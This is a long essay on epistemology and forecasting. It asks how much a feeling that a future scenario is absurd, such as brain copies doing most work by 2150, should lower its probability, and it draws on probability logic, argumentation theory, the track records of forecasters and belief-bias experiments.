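A weaker version of the shift treats disbelief as counting against a theory without settling the matter. Its best-known statement comes from David Lewis, whose own theory met with a great deal of disbelief. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he defended modal realism, the view that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. On this view, other worlds are the same kind of thing as ours and just as real. They differ only in what happens in them, and some contain talking donkeys.

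People often responded with what Lewis called the incredulous stare. Healy (2002), in *David Lewis*, describes it as a look of sheer disbelief, perhaps with some ridicule, that comes with no substantive counterargument. deRosset (2023), in notes for a course on the book, says more gently that people just can't get themselves to believe him. The stare is the purest form of smell-test objection because it expresses disbelief without giving any argument.

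Lewis agreed that his view contradicted common sense to an extreme degree, and he thought it entirely proper to count this as a serious disadvantage. But he denied that common sense has absolute authority. He respected it because he thought theorists have limited powers and would probably do badly if they threw out everything they believed and started again. In his view, they should depart from existing opinion only when they gain enough by it. Nolan, a philosopher who has written about Lewis's method, treats science and common sense as its starting points and this weighing of advantages and disadvantages as one of its main parts.

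Lewis thought his worlds could explain what it means for something to be possible, or to be true if things had gone differently, and that rival theories could not explain this as well without assumptions that were just as hard to accept. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lewis, On the Plurality of Worlds* (2020), a sheet of questions for students, sums up his reason for belief in his own phrase, "the price is right", and asks whether it is. He also tried to show that his theory demanded less than it seemed to. As Oberlin College's *Modal Realism* explains, he distinguished between asking people to believe in a new kind of thing and asking them to believe in more things of a kind they already accept. Everyone accepts one world, and he was only asking for more of them. This probably didn't reassure people who objected to how many things, donkeys included, his theory says exist.

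He had no method for deciding how high a price is too high, and said that he did not see how anything could be said about it. His own practice also varied. Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports (2024), reproduces a passage in which Lewis considers supposed proofs that time or consciousness is unreal, or that there are no people. There he is as firm as Moore: it is "ever so much more likely" that the argument has gone wrong than that any such thing is true. (Leiter himself has more sympathy for the Marxist philosopher Antonio Gramsci, who was suspicious of common sense.)

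Lewis seems to be asking for a hearing that he refuses to others, but he can be defended. The conclusions he refuses to consider deny things that everyone constantly experiences, such as the passing of time. His own conclusion, modal realism, adds worlds that nobody could ever observe, so nobody's experience contradicts it. Similarly, a scenario set in 2150 does not contradict anything people have seen, even though it may clash with what they expect.

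A forecaster can't use the other half of Lewis's method, which was to treat modal realism's usefulness to philosophers as a reason to believe it. Hanson's ems might turn out to be extremely useful for teaching economics, but that wouldn't make them more likely to exist. Only support for its premises can offset a forecast's implausibility. Both are matters of probability, so we can say something after all about how much the implausibility should count against the forecast.

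### How much doubt the premises must absorb

The philosopher and logician Ernest Adams worked out how doubt passes between the premises of a valid argument and its conclusion, and gave a textbook account in *A Primer of Probability Logic* (1998). He defined the uncertainty of a claim as one minus its probability. His result is that in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot be greater than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. It takes three steps to prove:

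1. The argument is valid, so in every possible future in which the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false.
2. The probability that the conclusion is false therefore cannot be greater than the probability that at least one premise is false.
3. The probability that at least one premise is false cannot be greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, because the sum counts a future with two false premises twice.

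The speaker's premises have uncertainties of 0.01, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.56. Anyone who accepts those figures has to give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.44. This is lower than the 0.51 that came from multiplying because it allows for the worst case, in which no two premises ever fail together. (The bound also holds for conditional figures like the speaker's, since the chance that a given premise is the first to fail is never more than its conditional uncertainty.)

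The result also constrains a listener who doubts the conclusion. A critic who gives the conclusion a probability of 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.95 about it, so the critic's uncertainties about the premises must add up to at least 0.95. The speaker's add up to only 0.56, so the critic must doubt one or more premises more than the speaker does, by at least 0.39 in total.

Suppose the critic accepts the speaker's probabilities for premises 1, 2 and 4 and puts all the extra doubt on premise 3, the one about scanning. Those three premises contribute 0.16 of the doubt, so premise 3 must contribute at least 0.79, and the critic can give it a probability of at most 0.21. The figure is lower still if the premises are independent, meaning that each is just as likely whether or not the others are true, and the conclusion can be true only if all four premises are. The four probabilities must then multiply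 to 0.05, so premise 3 gets 0.05 ÷ (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.06, compared with the speaker's 0.6.

(Independence is easier to accept if premise 4 is about what employers would do with copies if they had them in time. Whether they would hire the copies then has little to do with whether anyone manages to make them.)

The figures 0.21 and 0.06 describe critics with quite different opinions. Suppose scientists announce in 2100 that they have scanned a brain and modelled its cells. The critic at 0.06 had no serious doubts about anything else and should now give the conclusion 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.85. The critic at 0.21 should give it only 0.05 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.24, because reaching 0.21 required supposing that something else goes wrong in most futures where scanning works. It is therefore useful to ask anyone who rejects the scenario, "How likely would you think it if the scanners worked?" If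 the answer is near 0.85, the whole dispute is about scanning. Even conclusive evidence that scanning works would leave most of the disagreement in place if the answer is near 0.24.

Speakers like to ask a different question: "Which premise do you deny?" This can be unfair, because a critic can consistently find every premise likely and still give the conclusion a 1 in 20 chance. With four premises, the critic could spread the 0.95 of doubt evenly, giving each premise an uncertainty of about 0.24 and a probability of about 0.76. This is an odd position, because it requires that no two premises fail together. If the four are independent, at least one must have a probability of 0.47 or less. But the position becomes easier to hold as the number of premises grows. With ten independent premises, a critic can give each one a probability of 0.74, so that none looks false, and still give the conclusion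 only 0.05.

For the same reason, Moore only needed to be more confident about the pencil than he was that all of Russell's assumptions were true together. He compared it with each assumption separately, which is a stricter test. Suppose a listener gives each of four independent premises a probability of 0.8. The probability that all four are true is about 0.41, so if the conclusion is true only when all four are, the listener should give it a 0.59 probability of being false. The listener is right to reject the conclusion, despite being less sure that it is false than that any one premise is true.

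### Which premise takes the blame

Adams's result gives the total amount of doubt but does not divide it among the premises. Physicists face a similar problem when a prediction fails. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction also requires assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much of the rest of physics. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the symptoms of the whole patient, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a broken watch apart and examine each piece. A listener who is sure only that the conclusion is false has the same difficulty with the premises.

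Duhem left it to scientists' good sense to decide which premise to reject. Jon Dorling proposed a way to calculate how far to blame each premise in "Bayesian Personalism, the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes, and Duhem's Problem" (1979). One of his examples was a nineteenth-century puzzle about the Moon, whose motion was speeding up by more than Newton's theory predicted. The prediction relied on the theory and on an assumption that friction from the tides was too weak to matter. Dorling gave the theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. He then estimated how likely the observed motion would have been if either or both were false, and updated the probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The theory stayed at about 0.9, while the assumption fell to about 0.003. Astronomers who kept Newton's theory and blamed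 the tides therefore had a reason beyond loyalty to the theory.

The calculation for brain copies is simpler. If we again assume that the premises are independent and that there is no other route to the conclusion, the conclusion is false exactly when at least one premise is false. The probability of that is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. So if someone learned for certain that the conclusion was false, the new probability that a given premise is false would be its old probability of being false divided by 0.49.

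| Premise | Probability that it is false, on the speaker's figures | If the conclusion is certainly false | If the conclusion has a probability of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A mind depends only on brain structure that people could copy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2. Computers become cheap enough | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3. Scientists scan and model brains in time | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 4. Employers put the copies to work | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

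The third column adds up to more than 1 because two premises can be false together. Each premise's probability of being false roughly doubles, but a probability that started near zero stays near zero, and most of the doubt falls on the weakest premise. The last column is for a critic who is 95% sure, rather than certain, that the conclusion is false, so it multiplies each figure in the third column by 0.95.

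This critic now gives premise 3 a probability of 0.23, which is above the earlier maximum of 0.21 only because the critic now has some doubt about the other premises too. The premises are also no longer independent. The critic is nearly sure that at least one of them is false, so learning that the scanners work should make the critic doubt the others more.

Which premise a listener should doubt most depends heavily on the probabilities they start with. A listener who agrees with the neuroscientists might give premise 1 a probability of 0.4 and keep the rest of the speaker's numbers. If the conclusion is false, this listener should think premise 1 is false with a probability of about 0.75 and premise 3 with a probability of about 0.50. Two people in the same audience can therefore be equally confident that the scenario is absurd but disagree about whether the problem is engineering or the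 nature of the mind. A speaker who responds only by explaining the microscopy will address just one of these objections.

In Dorling's Moon example, astronomers knew how fast the Moon was moving as well as that the prediction had failed, and that detail pointed toward the tides. The table has no comparable detail, because a bare feeling that the conclusion is false doesn't indicate which premise failed. If 2150 arrived and cheap, competent copies sat idle because governments had banned their employment, the failure would be due entirely to premise 4, whatever the starting probabilities were. Until then, the critic can only divide the doubt according to how doubtful each premise already was. That is a reason to examine premise 3 first, but the calculation provides no new evidence about brain scanners.

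### Attacks on premises, steps and conclusions

Some computer scientists and logicians study disagreement without probabilities. They write down the arguments on each side, record which ones attack which, and work out which arguments a reasonable person could accept. One widely used system is ASPIC+, which Sanjay Modgil and Henry Prakken describe in *The ASPIC+ Framework for Structured Argumentation* (2014). It builds on John Pollock's distinction between undercutting and rebutting defeaters and adds attacks on premises. Suppose the speaker defends premise 3 by saying, "The head of a large laboratory says it will scan a whole brain by 2100, so it probably will." A critic could attack this argument in three ways.

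| Name of the attack | What the critic attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | A premise | "She never said that." |
| Undercutting | The step from the premises to the conclusion | "She says that whenever she needs money." |
| Rebutting | The conclusion | "It will not, because no laboratory could store the images." |

The word "rebuttal" can mislead here, because in argumentation theory to *rebut* an argument is to attack its conclusion. A premise rebuttal therefore counts in ASPIC+ as undermining or undercutting, never as rebutting. The smell-test objection is the one that resembles a rebuttal. It can even be made without supporting reasons, because ASPIC+ treats a single premise as a very short argument. "Copies will not do the work" is then the listener's own premise, and the speaker may attack it like any other.

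ASPIC+ restricts which conclusions a critic can rebut. It separates *defeasible* steps, which normally hold but have exceptions, from *strict* steps, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion. The step from the head of the laboratory's promise to the scanner is defeasible, so a critic may accept the promise and deny the scanner. The step from the four premises to the conclusion about 2150 is strict, so a critic who rejects that conclusion cannot attack it directly and has to attack something earlier in the argument.

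A listener who can offer only disbelief in the conclusion can still attack a premise, thanks to a requirement called closure under transposition. If a system includes a strict rule, it must also include every rule formed by swapping the conclusion with one premise and negating both. The brain-copy argument has the rule "if premises 1, 2, 3 and 4 are true, then copies will do much of the work". Transposition adds the rule "if premises 1, 2 and 4 are true and copies will not do much of the work, then premise 3 is false", and three more rules for the other premises. Each added rule expresses a Moorean shift, using disbelief in the conclusion to attack a premise.

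The listener now has four attacks, one on each premise, and so again faces Duhem's problem of which premise to reject. ASPIC+ handles this by ranking arguments, so that an attack fails if the attacking argument is weaker than its target. One way to rank an argument is by its weakest part. Suppose the listener accepts the speaker's figures as a ranking and puts the denial of the conclusion at 0.95. The attack on premise 3 relies on premises 1, 2 and 4 and the denial, the weakest of which is at 0.9, so it defeats premise 3, which is at 0.6. The attack on premise 4 relies on premise 3, at 0.6, and fails because premise 4 is at 0.9. The attacks on premises 1 and 2 fail for the same reason. Only the weakest premise is defeated, much as in Dorling's calculation.

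The two methods give different results for long arguments. Ten independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, have a joint probability of only about 0.35, so a listener can consistently be 65% sure that the conclusion is false. But ranking the argument by its weakest part gives it 0.9, which outranks the listener's denial at 0.65. This ranking ignores how small doubts add up and so overrates long arguments from fairly good premises, which makes Adams's sum the safer guide for a scenario with many steps.

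Transposition also requires a listener who attacks premise 3 to assert premises 1, 2 and 4, which the listener may not believe. Martin Caminada, Sanjay Modgil and Nir Oren avoid this in *Preferences and Unrestricted Rebut* (2014) with a system that lets a critic attack the conclusion of a strict step directly, as long as some earlier part of the argument is open to doubt. They argue that this is closer to how people disagree. For example, a listener can say "that will not happen" without taking a position on the nature of the mind.

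Unrestricted rebut can lead to accepting claims that can't all be true. Suppose three friends each want to ride a tandem that seats two. If any two of them ride, the third cannot, so each pair of wishes gives a strict argument against the third. Under unrestricted rebut, the third wish can attack that argument, and some rules for choosing acceptable arguments then allow the conclusion that all three friends will ride. The most cautious standard rule avoids this by accepting none of the three wishes. The listener to the brain-copy talk needs some of the same caution. They may reject the conclusion without saying which premise is wrong, but they can't then go on agreeing with all four premises.

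## How much evidence a sense of absurdity carries

The critic who gave the brain-copy conclusion a probability of 0.05 may have done so only because it felt absurd. That feeling is still evidence against the conclusion if people find false scenarios absurd more often than true ones. The strength of that evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which here is the share of false scenarios that seem absurd divided by the share of true ones that do.

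### Two listeners with the same feeling

If 100 of 200 scenarios will come true, a listener who knows nothing else should give each one a probability of 0.50. If 90 of the false scenarios and 60 of the true ones seem absurd to this listener, then 60 of the 150 absurd-seeming scenarios are true, and the listener should lower the probability of each of those 150 to 0.40. A second listener, who finds 95 of the false scenarios absurd but only 5 of the true ones, should lower the probability of an absurd-seeming scenario to 0.05, because only 5 of the 100 that seem absurd are true.

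| | Share of false scenarios that seem absurd | Share of true scenarios that seem absurd | Likelihood ratio | Probability if it seems absurd | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First listener | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Second listener | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

(All of these figures are hypothetical.)

Both listeners laugh at nearly all false scenarios, so neither can cite that as proof of good judgment. They differ in how often they laugh at true ones. That rate alone limits the strength of the evidence, because at most 100% of false scenarios can seem absurd. If 60% of true scenarios seem absurd to the first listener, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7, and even an intense feeling of absurdity shouldn't lower a probability of 0.5 to below about 0.37. The first listener learns more when a scenario *doesn't* seem absurd, because nearly all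 false ones do.

The speaker's figures gave the brain-copy scenario a probability of 0.51. The first listener's ratio would reduce that to 0.41, and the second's to 0.05. So a critic who accepts the reasoning behind the 0.51 but lowers it to 0.05 solely because the scenario feels absurd is claiming to be about as good a judge as the second listener.

### Counting the feeling once

A listener can count a scenario's absurdity twice, first by giving the scenario a low prior probability and then by lowering that probability after hearing the argument because the conclusion sounds absurd. Cutting the odds by the same factor each time would take the probability from 0.50 to 0.05 and then to about 0.003, although the second cut rests only on the same feeling as the first. Someone who starts at 0.05 may still ask for extraordinary evidence before accepting the scenario, but the 0.05 already accounts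 for the absurdity.

As with the Moorean shift, the feeling also adds nothing if it comes from a doubt about scanning that the listener has already counted against premise 3. It therefore helps to ask people what they know that makes the scenario seem absurd. If they name a fact, they should put the fact into the estimate and leave the feeling out. The feeling has to serve as evidence in its own right only when they can't name anything, which is common, since people often recognise a bad idea before they can explain what is wrong with it. (Some speakers go further and say that surface weirdness stops mattering altogether once a listener has heard the argument.)

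### Yudkowsky's case against the heuristic

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, argued that when people forecast the distant future, the feeling is worse than useless. The absurdity heuristic is the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it is unlike what one is used to. Yudkowsky grants that the habit usually works, since the vast majority of objects do not fall upward. He describes three circumstances in which it misleads:

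- *We know the underlying laws.* Someone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation, however odd a rising object looks. His historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whose accusers in a 1913 fraud case called it absurd to claim that people would soon transmit the human voice across the Atlantic.
- *We have abstract evidence that ought to override the first impression.* Yudkowsky's example is studies that he takes to show that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health, which people reject because medicine cures. (Economists still argue about those studies, so it isn't his best example.)
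- *The surface of things is changing.* Yudkowsky thinks the everyday rules of life are unstable over periods of about fifty years, so a correct description of the future would usually have sounded absurd in advance.

He claims that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has done worse than *maximum entropy*, or spreading probability as evenly as possible over the outcomes. People who cried "Absurd!" would have done better to say "I don't know". He does not conclude that anything can happen. As far as anyone knows, no event of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. (A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy.)

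Yudkowsky is right only if more than about 15% of absurd-sounding forecasts come true, by one standard way of scoring forecasters. It gives them a penalty equal to the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. Someone who always says 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 each time. Someone who says 1% whenever a forecast sounds absurd gets 0.01 if it fails and 4.6 if it comes true. If about 15% of the absurd-sounding forecasts come true, the two have the same average penalty, and if more do, the second person does worse.

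One commenter on the post imagined someone who calls things absurd, means they have a 1% chance of being true, and is right nine times out of ten. The commenter pointed out that the occasional failures incur very large penalties. This person's average penalty is 0.47, compared with 0.33 for someone who said 10% each time. But despite being badly overconfident, this person still does better than someone who says 50% each time, which amounts to "I don't know" and has an average penalty of 0.69.

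Someone who doesn't know also need not assign 50%. A person who can think of twenty ways the work of 2150 might get done, and has no idea which is right, would give brain copies 5%, the same as the scornful critic. Whether the critic has done worse than the ignorant person depends partly on how many possibilities the ignorant person distinguishes, and Yudkowsky's post doesn't settle that.

The best reply in the comments objects to the choice of examples. The commenter called things that sounded absurd a hundred years ago and then happened a "highly self-selected sample". He thought the heuristic would have done a fair bit better than maximum entropy across all the predictions made in 1900, and he remembered reading a list of predictions from that year and finding perhaps half of them roughly right. Such a list is the right kind to look at, but it doesn't prove his point because he didn't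 say how many of the successful predictions had sounded absurd.

He later separated two meanings of "absurd". A person may mean that a claim looks implausible on the surface, or that its probability is below about 1%. He thought surface implausibility was some evidence against a claim, but that for a forecast about the distant future it could never by itself justify a probability that low. This seems right, as the two listeners show. A feeling of absurdity is some evidence if it is even modestly more common with false scenarios than with true ones, but to lower a probability from even odds to 1%, it would have to be 99 times as common with false ones.

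### What else makes an idea seem silly

People also dismiss ideas for reasons that have little to do with whether they are true. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, discusses the press coverage of a Cambridge project on threats to human survival. Newspapers illustrated the story with red-eyed robot heads, whatever the researchers had said about the actual danger. The post describes a *silliness heuristic*, in which people decide from the surface of a message whether to consider it at all, and divides silliness into four kinds:

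| Kind of silliness | Why people dismiss the idea |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | It seems obviously wrong, defies common sense or lacks credible support |
| Practical | Nothing would change for them if it were true |
| Social | Taking it seriously would make them look foolish or link them to the wrong people |
| Political | Discussing it might do harm, offend a sacred value or get no support |

Only epistemic silliness bears directly on whether the idea is true. The other three kinds may be good reasons to avoid discussing it, but if a true scenario is as likely to embarrass people as a false one, embarrassment has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate. The four kinds feel much the same, though, and according to the post, an idea can also seem silly because it resembles a silly one. Brain copies, for example, resemble the plots of many films. A listener could test for this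 by imagining the same four premises in a dull report from an insurance company. If they seem less absurd there, the difference probably came from the association with films.

The post argues that we should expect our intuitions about future technologies to be unreliable, because those technologies lie outside our experience, and that it is overconfident to reject their risks without examining them. It also admits that people have to dismiss some ideas unexamined. Most of its readers would want astronomers to investigate an asteroid that might hit the Earth, but hardly any would pay for research into the risk from summoning demons. The post proposes that the effort spent checking an idea should grow with its estimated probability, its importance if true and the future effort that checking would save. This is good advice about how to spend time, but the probability is what people disagree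 about, and someone who thinks brain copies are as improbable as demons will still see no reason to check.

### Every argument stops somewhere

In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a defence of the smell test that goes beyond saying it usually works. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi development whose plans include a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and his main argument against it was that it was absurd. The post answers a reader who worried that dismissing ideas because they sound absurd is a known bias, and that Alexander himself believes things many people find absurd, such as the multiverse and the dangers of AI.

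Alexander replies that every argument eventually rests on a judgment of absurdity, because no one can finish questioning every assumption. Suppose he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. He would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else, because the alternative is absurd. He could research Saudi construction costs to support that assumption, but he would then be assuming, for the same reason, that the Saudis aren't secretly developing amazing building technology.

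When he writes, his rule is to stop at the first level where the audience agrees. Nobody he was addressing thought Neom was a good idea, so he could just point at it. Under this rule, he shouldn't mock an idea when people are on both sides. As a young man he read a book of pseudoscientific studies of ESP and looked for rebuttals, but the sceptics he found only laughed, which didn't help him. He also worries that readers who already thought Neom absurd will treat his agreement as further evidence, even though he had thought about it no harder than they had, and that many of them will therefore count the same impression twice.

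The argument shows that nobody can do without judgments of absurdity, but it doesn't show that every level is equally good. "A skyscraper as long as Ireland is absurd" is a judgment about a kind of building nobody has tried to put up, while "No country can build ten times more cheaply than all the others" is about construction costs, which people have plenty of experience with. Going down a level is worthwhile only when it replaces a judgment about something strange with one about something more familiar.

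The critic of brain copies can do the same. Suppose that scanning a human brain in enough detail would take 5,000 years with today's microscopes (another made-up figure). To reject premise 3, the critic now has to find it absurd that imaging could become a few hundred times faster in a century. That claim is much easier to assess than "software copies of people are absurd", because engineers have records of how fast microscopes, cameras and computers have improved. The critic may still be right, but the feeling is now about something a person could have learned to judge well.

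Alexander finds it harder to say when someone thinking alone should stop, and he calls his own answer mediocre. Its most useful part is calibration training, in which people write down predictions with probabilities and count how often they are right. If things they call 1% likely happen a third of the time, they are dismissing ideas too early. But this training gives quick feedback only on near-term questions, and someone who is excellent at predicting next year's elections could still be poor at predicting 2150.

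He also suggests asking why an idea came to one's attention. Someone who wonders for no reason whether a random number below a million will be 282,058 can dismiss the possibility without much thought. Neom deserves more thought because the Saudi government backed it, and anyone who dismisses it has to explain why a government would waste $500 billion. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac whose subjects are afraid to contradict him. He concedes that this is an attack on the people behind the idea, a kind of argument he normally hates. But it is fair to ask how likely a government like that would be to back a project that could work, and how likely it would be to back one that couldn't.

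### Failures of nerve

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected cases in which experts laughed at something that then happened. In a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he calls it a *failure of nerve* when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see the inescapable conclusion. Most of his examples come from aviation and space flight. The website Fabius Maximus reprinted the chapter as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017).

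In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton used a calculation that anyone can check to dismiss the "foolish idea" of shooting at the Moon. To escape the Earth's gravity, he wrote, a projectile must travel at 7 miles a second. A gram moving at that speed has 15,180 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive, releases less than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it would need to escape the Earth, even with nothing to carry, and that the proposal "appears to be basically impossible".

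The arithmetic is right. Seven miles a second is about 11.3 kilometres a second, and half the square of that speed gives 63,000 joules per gram, or about 15,200 calories. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the explosive does not have to escape. It can burn near the ground and give its energy to something lighter. Clarke points out that Bickerton's figures only imply at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine for each pound of payload, and far more once the rocket has to lift its own tanks and motors. He adds that mixtures such as kerosene and liquid oxygen hold much more energy for their weight. In 1959 a Soviet rocket burning those fuels delivered half a ton to the Moon. (According to a note in the reprint, Bickerton was discussing a cannon. His mistake is the same either way, since a cannon's charge stays behind too.)

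Clarke tells a similar story about the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. By 1962 the requirement had fallen to roughly one ton per pound. Clarke found no fault in Campbell's mathematics, but Campbell had chosen a wasteful route and an acceleration so slow that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity at low altitude.

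Both men went beyond a smell test and rebutted a premise with numbers, but their rebuttals were wrong. Clarke's explanation is that people who start out believing that something is impossible make assumptions that confirm it. If he is right, we learn less from the two men's mistakes about how reliable a sense of absurdity is than about how it affects the checking that follows.

Clarke concluded that calling a project fantastic is no argument against it, since most of what had happened in the previous fifty years was fantastic. If that were literally true, it would matter a great deal, because when a high share of truths sound absurd, the likelihood ratio stays low however many falsehoods sound absurd too. But Clarke had not counted how many of those developments sounded fantastic. He had promoted space flight himself and cheerfully admitted to enjoying "I told you so". He chose cases in which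 the scoffers lost and has no chapter on mocked projects that failed.

### The missing base rate

A sense of absurdity can be almost worthless as evidence even if critics are right that nearly every absurd-sounding idea turns out to be false, and defenders of strange scenarios are right that many true ideas once sounded absurd. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 scenarios will come true, and that a listener finds 60% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones absurd. Of the 8,970 that seem absurd, 99.3% are false, which is barely more than the 99% of all 10,000 that are false.

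To measure the likelihood ratio, someone would have to collect a large set of old forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out. They would then have to establish how absurd each one sounded at the time and compare those that came true with those that did not. Several people have scored old forecasts, so their work is the natural place to look.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for studies of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964, for example, predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so a record of 50% correct might reflect good judgment or overconfidence. In most cases nobody can tell how difficult the forecasts were, because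 there is nothing to compare them with.

One comparison Muehlhauser would have liked is between the experts' forecasts and a simple poll of broadly educated people taken at the same time. Such a poll would also roughly record how absurd each forecast sounded. He found that comparisons of this sort are often unavailable.

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from a project that the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. He reports the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He was answering people who doubted that anyone can say anything useful about the distant future, and who therefore doubted his claim that advanced AI could make this the most important century. He chose Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction and not for being right. Arb's researchers gathered about a third of the three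 writers' nonfiction, extracted the predictions related to technology, and scored them.

They also rated each prediction's "difficulty" from 1 to 5 by guessing how far it departed from conventional wisdom at the time. A 1 was already generally known, a 3 was speculative but on trend, a 4 was above trend or oddly detailed, and a 5 was "prescient", with no trend to follow. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out those that Arb scored as ambiguous or near misses.

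| Writer | Correct, out of all predictions | Correct, out of those rated 4 or 5 for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| All three | 171 of 389 (44%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |

If difficulty were the same thing as absurdity, we could calculate the likelihood ratio. Difficult predictions made up 37 of the 218 incorrect predictions (17%) and 25 of the 171 correct ones (15%). The ratio is about 1.2, which would lower a scenario's probability from 0.5 to 0.46. The writers differed greatly, however. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their difficult predictions than on the rest, while Heinlein got almost all of his difficult ones wrong. His ratio was about 7, so a strange forecast from him deserved much more suspicion than one from Clarke.

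A prediction can be difficult without sounding absurd, though. One of Asimov's difficult successes was his 1964 prediction that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in the works. Probably no one in 1964 would have found that absurd. The scorers also knew in 2022 what had happened, and it is easier to call a prediction "prescient" when it came true. This would make difficult predictions look more successful than they were, and so lower the ratio. Finally, the three writers published only predictions they were willing to put their names to, which presumably excluded many that even they found ridiculous.

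Karnofsky thinks the three did about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person might, though he allows that others could read the results differently. He reports similar figures for other forecasts. Reviewers judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. About half of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 came true, and his predictions for 2019 were false nearly three times as often as they were true. These records are a fair answer to the claim that all long-range forecasts are worthless, but overall success rates don't show how the absurd-sounding predictions compared with the rest.

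Automated scoring might eventually help. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model found 15 predictions, and Arb had found 14. Ten matched, and seven of those got the same score. Spicer did not try to rate difficulty, which he expected to be harder.

None of these reviewers recorded how absurd a forecast sounded when its author made it. The likelihood ratio of absurdity for long-range forecasts is therefore unmeasured, and both of the invented listeners are still possible. A critic who goes from 0.51 to 0.05 on the feeling alone has no data to support that step, and neither does a speaker who tells the audience to ignore the feeling. Given so little evidence, a ratio of 2 or 3 seems more defensible than 19. It would lower the probability of the brain-copy scenario from 0.51 to between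 0.26 and 0.34.

### When checking the premises is not checking

A careful listener might try to set the feeling aside and examine the argument, and psychologists have tested how well people do this. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic four short passages each, written like current-affairs articles. The students had to assume that everything in a passage was true and decide whether a given conclusion necessarily followed from it. The researchers varied whether the conclusion did follow and whether people would find it believable.

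One passage, for instance, contained the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which nearly everyone believes, because as far as the premises go, every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette. This is how many students said that the conclusion followed:

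| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows | 92% | 46% |
| The conclusion does not follow | 92% | 8% |

Psychologists call this *belief bias*. The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% of the time when the two conflicted. When a conclusion was believable, its logical validity made no difference to their answers. The experiment was small, but *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* notes that later studies have replicated and extended the effect.

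The students' verdicts also have likelihood ratios. If someone who finds a conclusion believable says the argument for it is valid, the report is worthless on these figures, because such people say so equally often whether or not it is true. If someone who finds the conclusion unbelievable says the argument is *invalid*, the ratio is 92 to 54, or about 1.7, since the students also rejected 54% of the valid arguments of that kind. But if that person admits that the conclusion follows, the ratio is 46 to 8, or nearly 6, though this is very rough because the 8% is only two students. The speaker should therefore give much more weight to a concession from someone who disbelieves the conclusion than to approval from someone who believes it.

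Psychologists disagree about the cause. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes an account called *selective scrutiny*, in which people look at the conclusion first and examine the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes another, in which people picture a situation that fits the premises, then look for a counterexample only if they dislike the conclusion. On either account, the sceptics in the brain-copy audience check the argument more than the enthusiasts do. That should make them better at finding real flaws, but it also gives them more chances to find imaginary ones, as Bickerton did.

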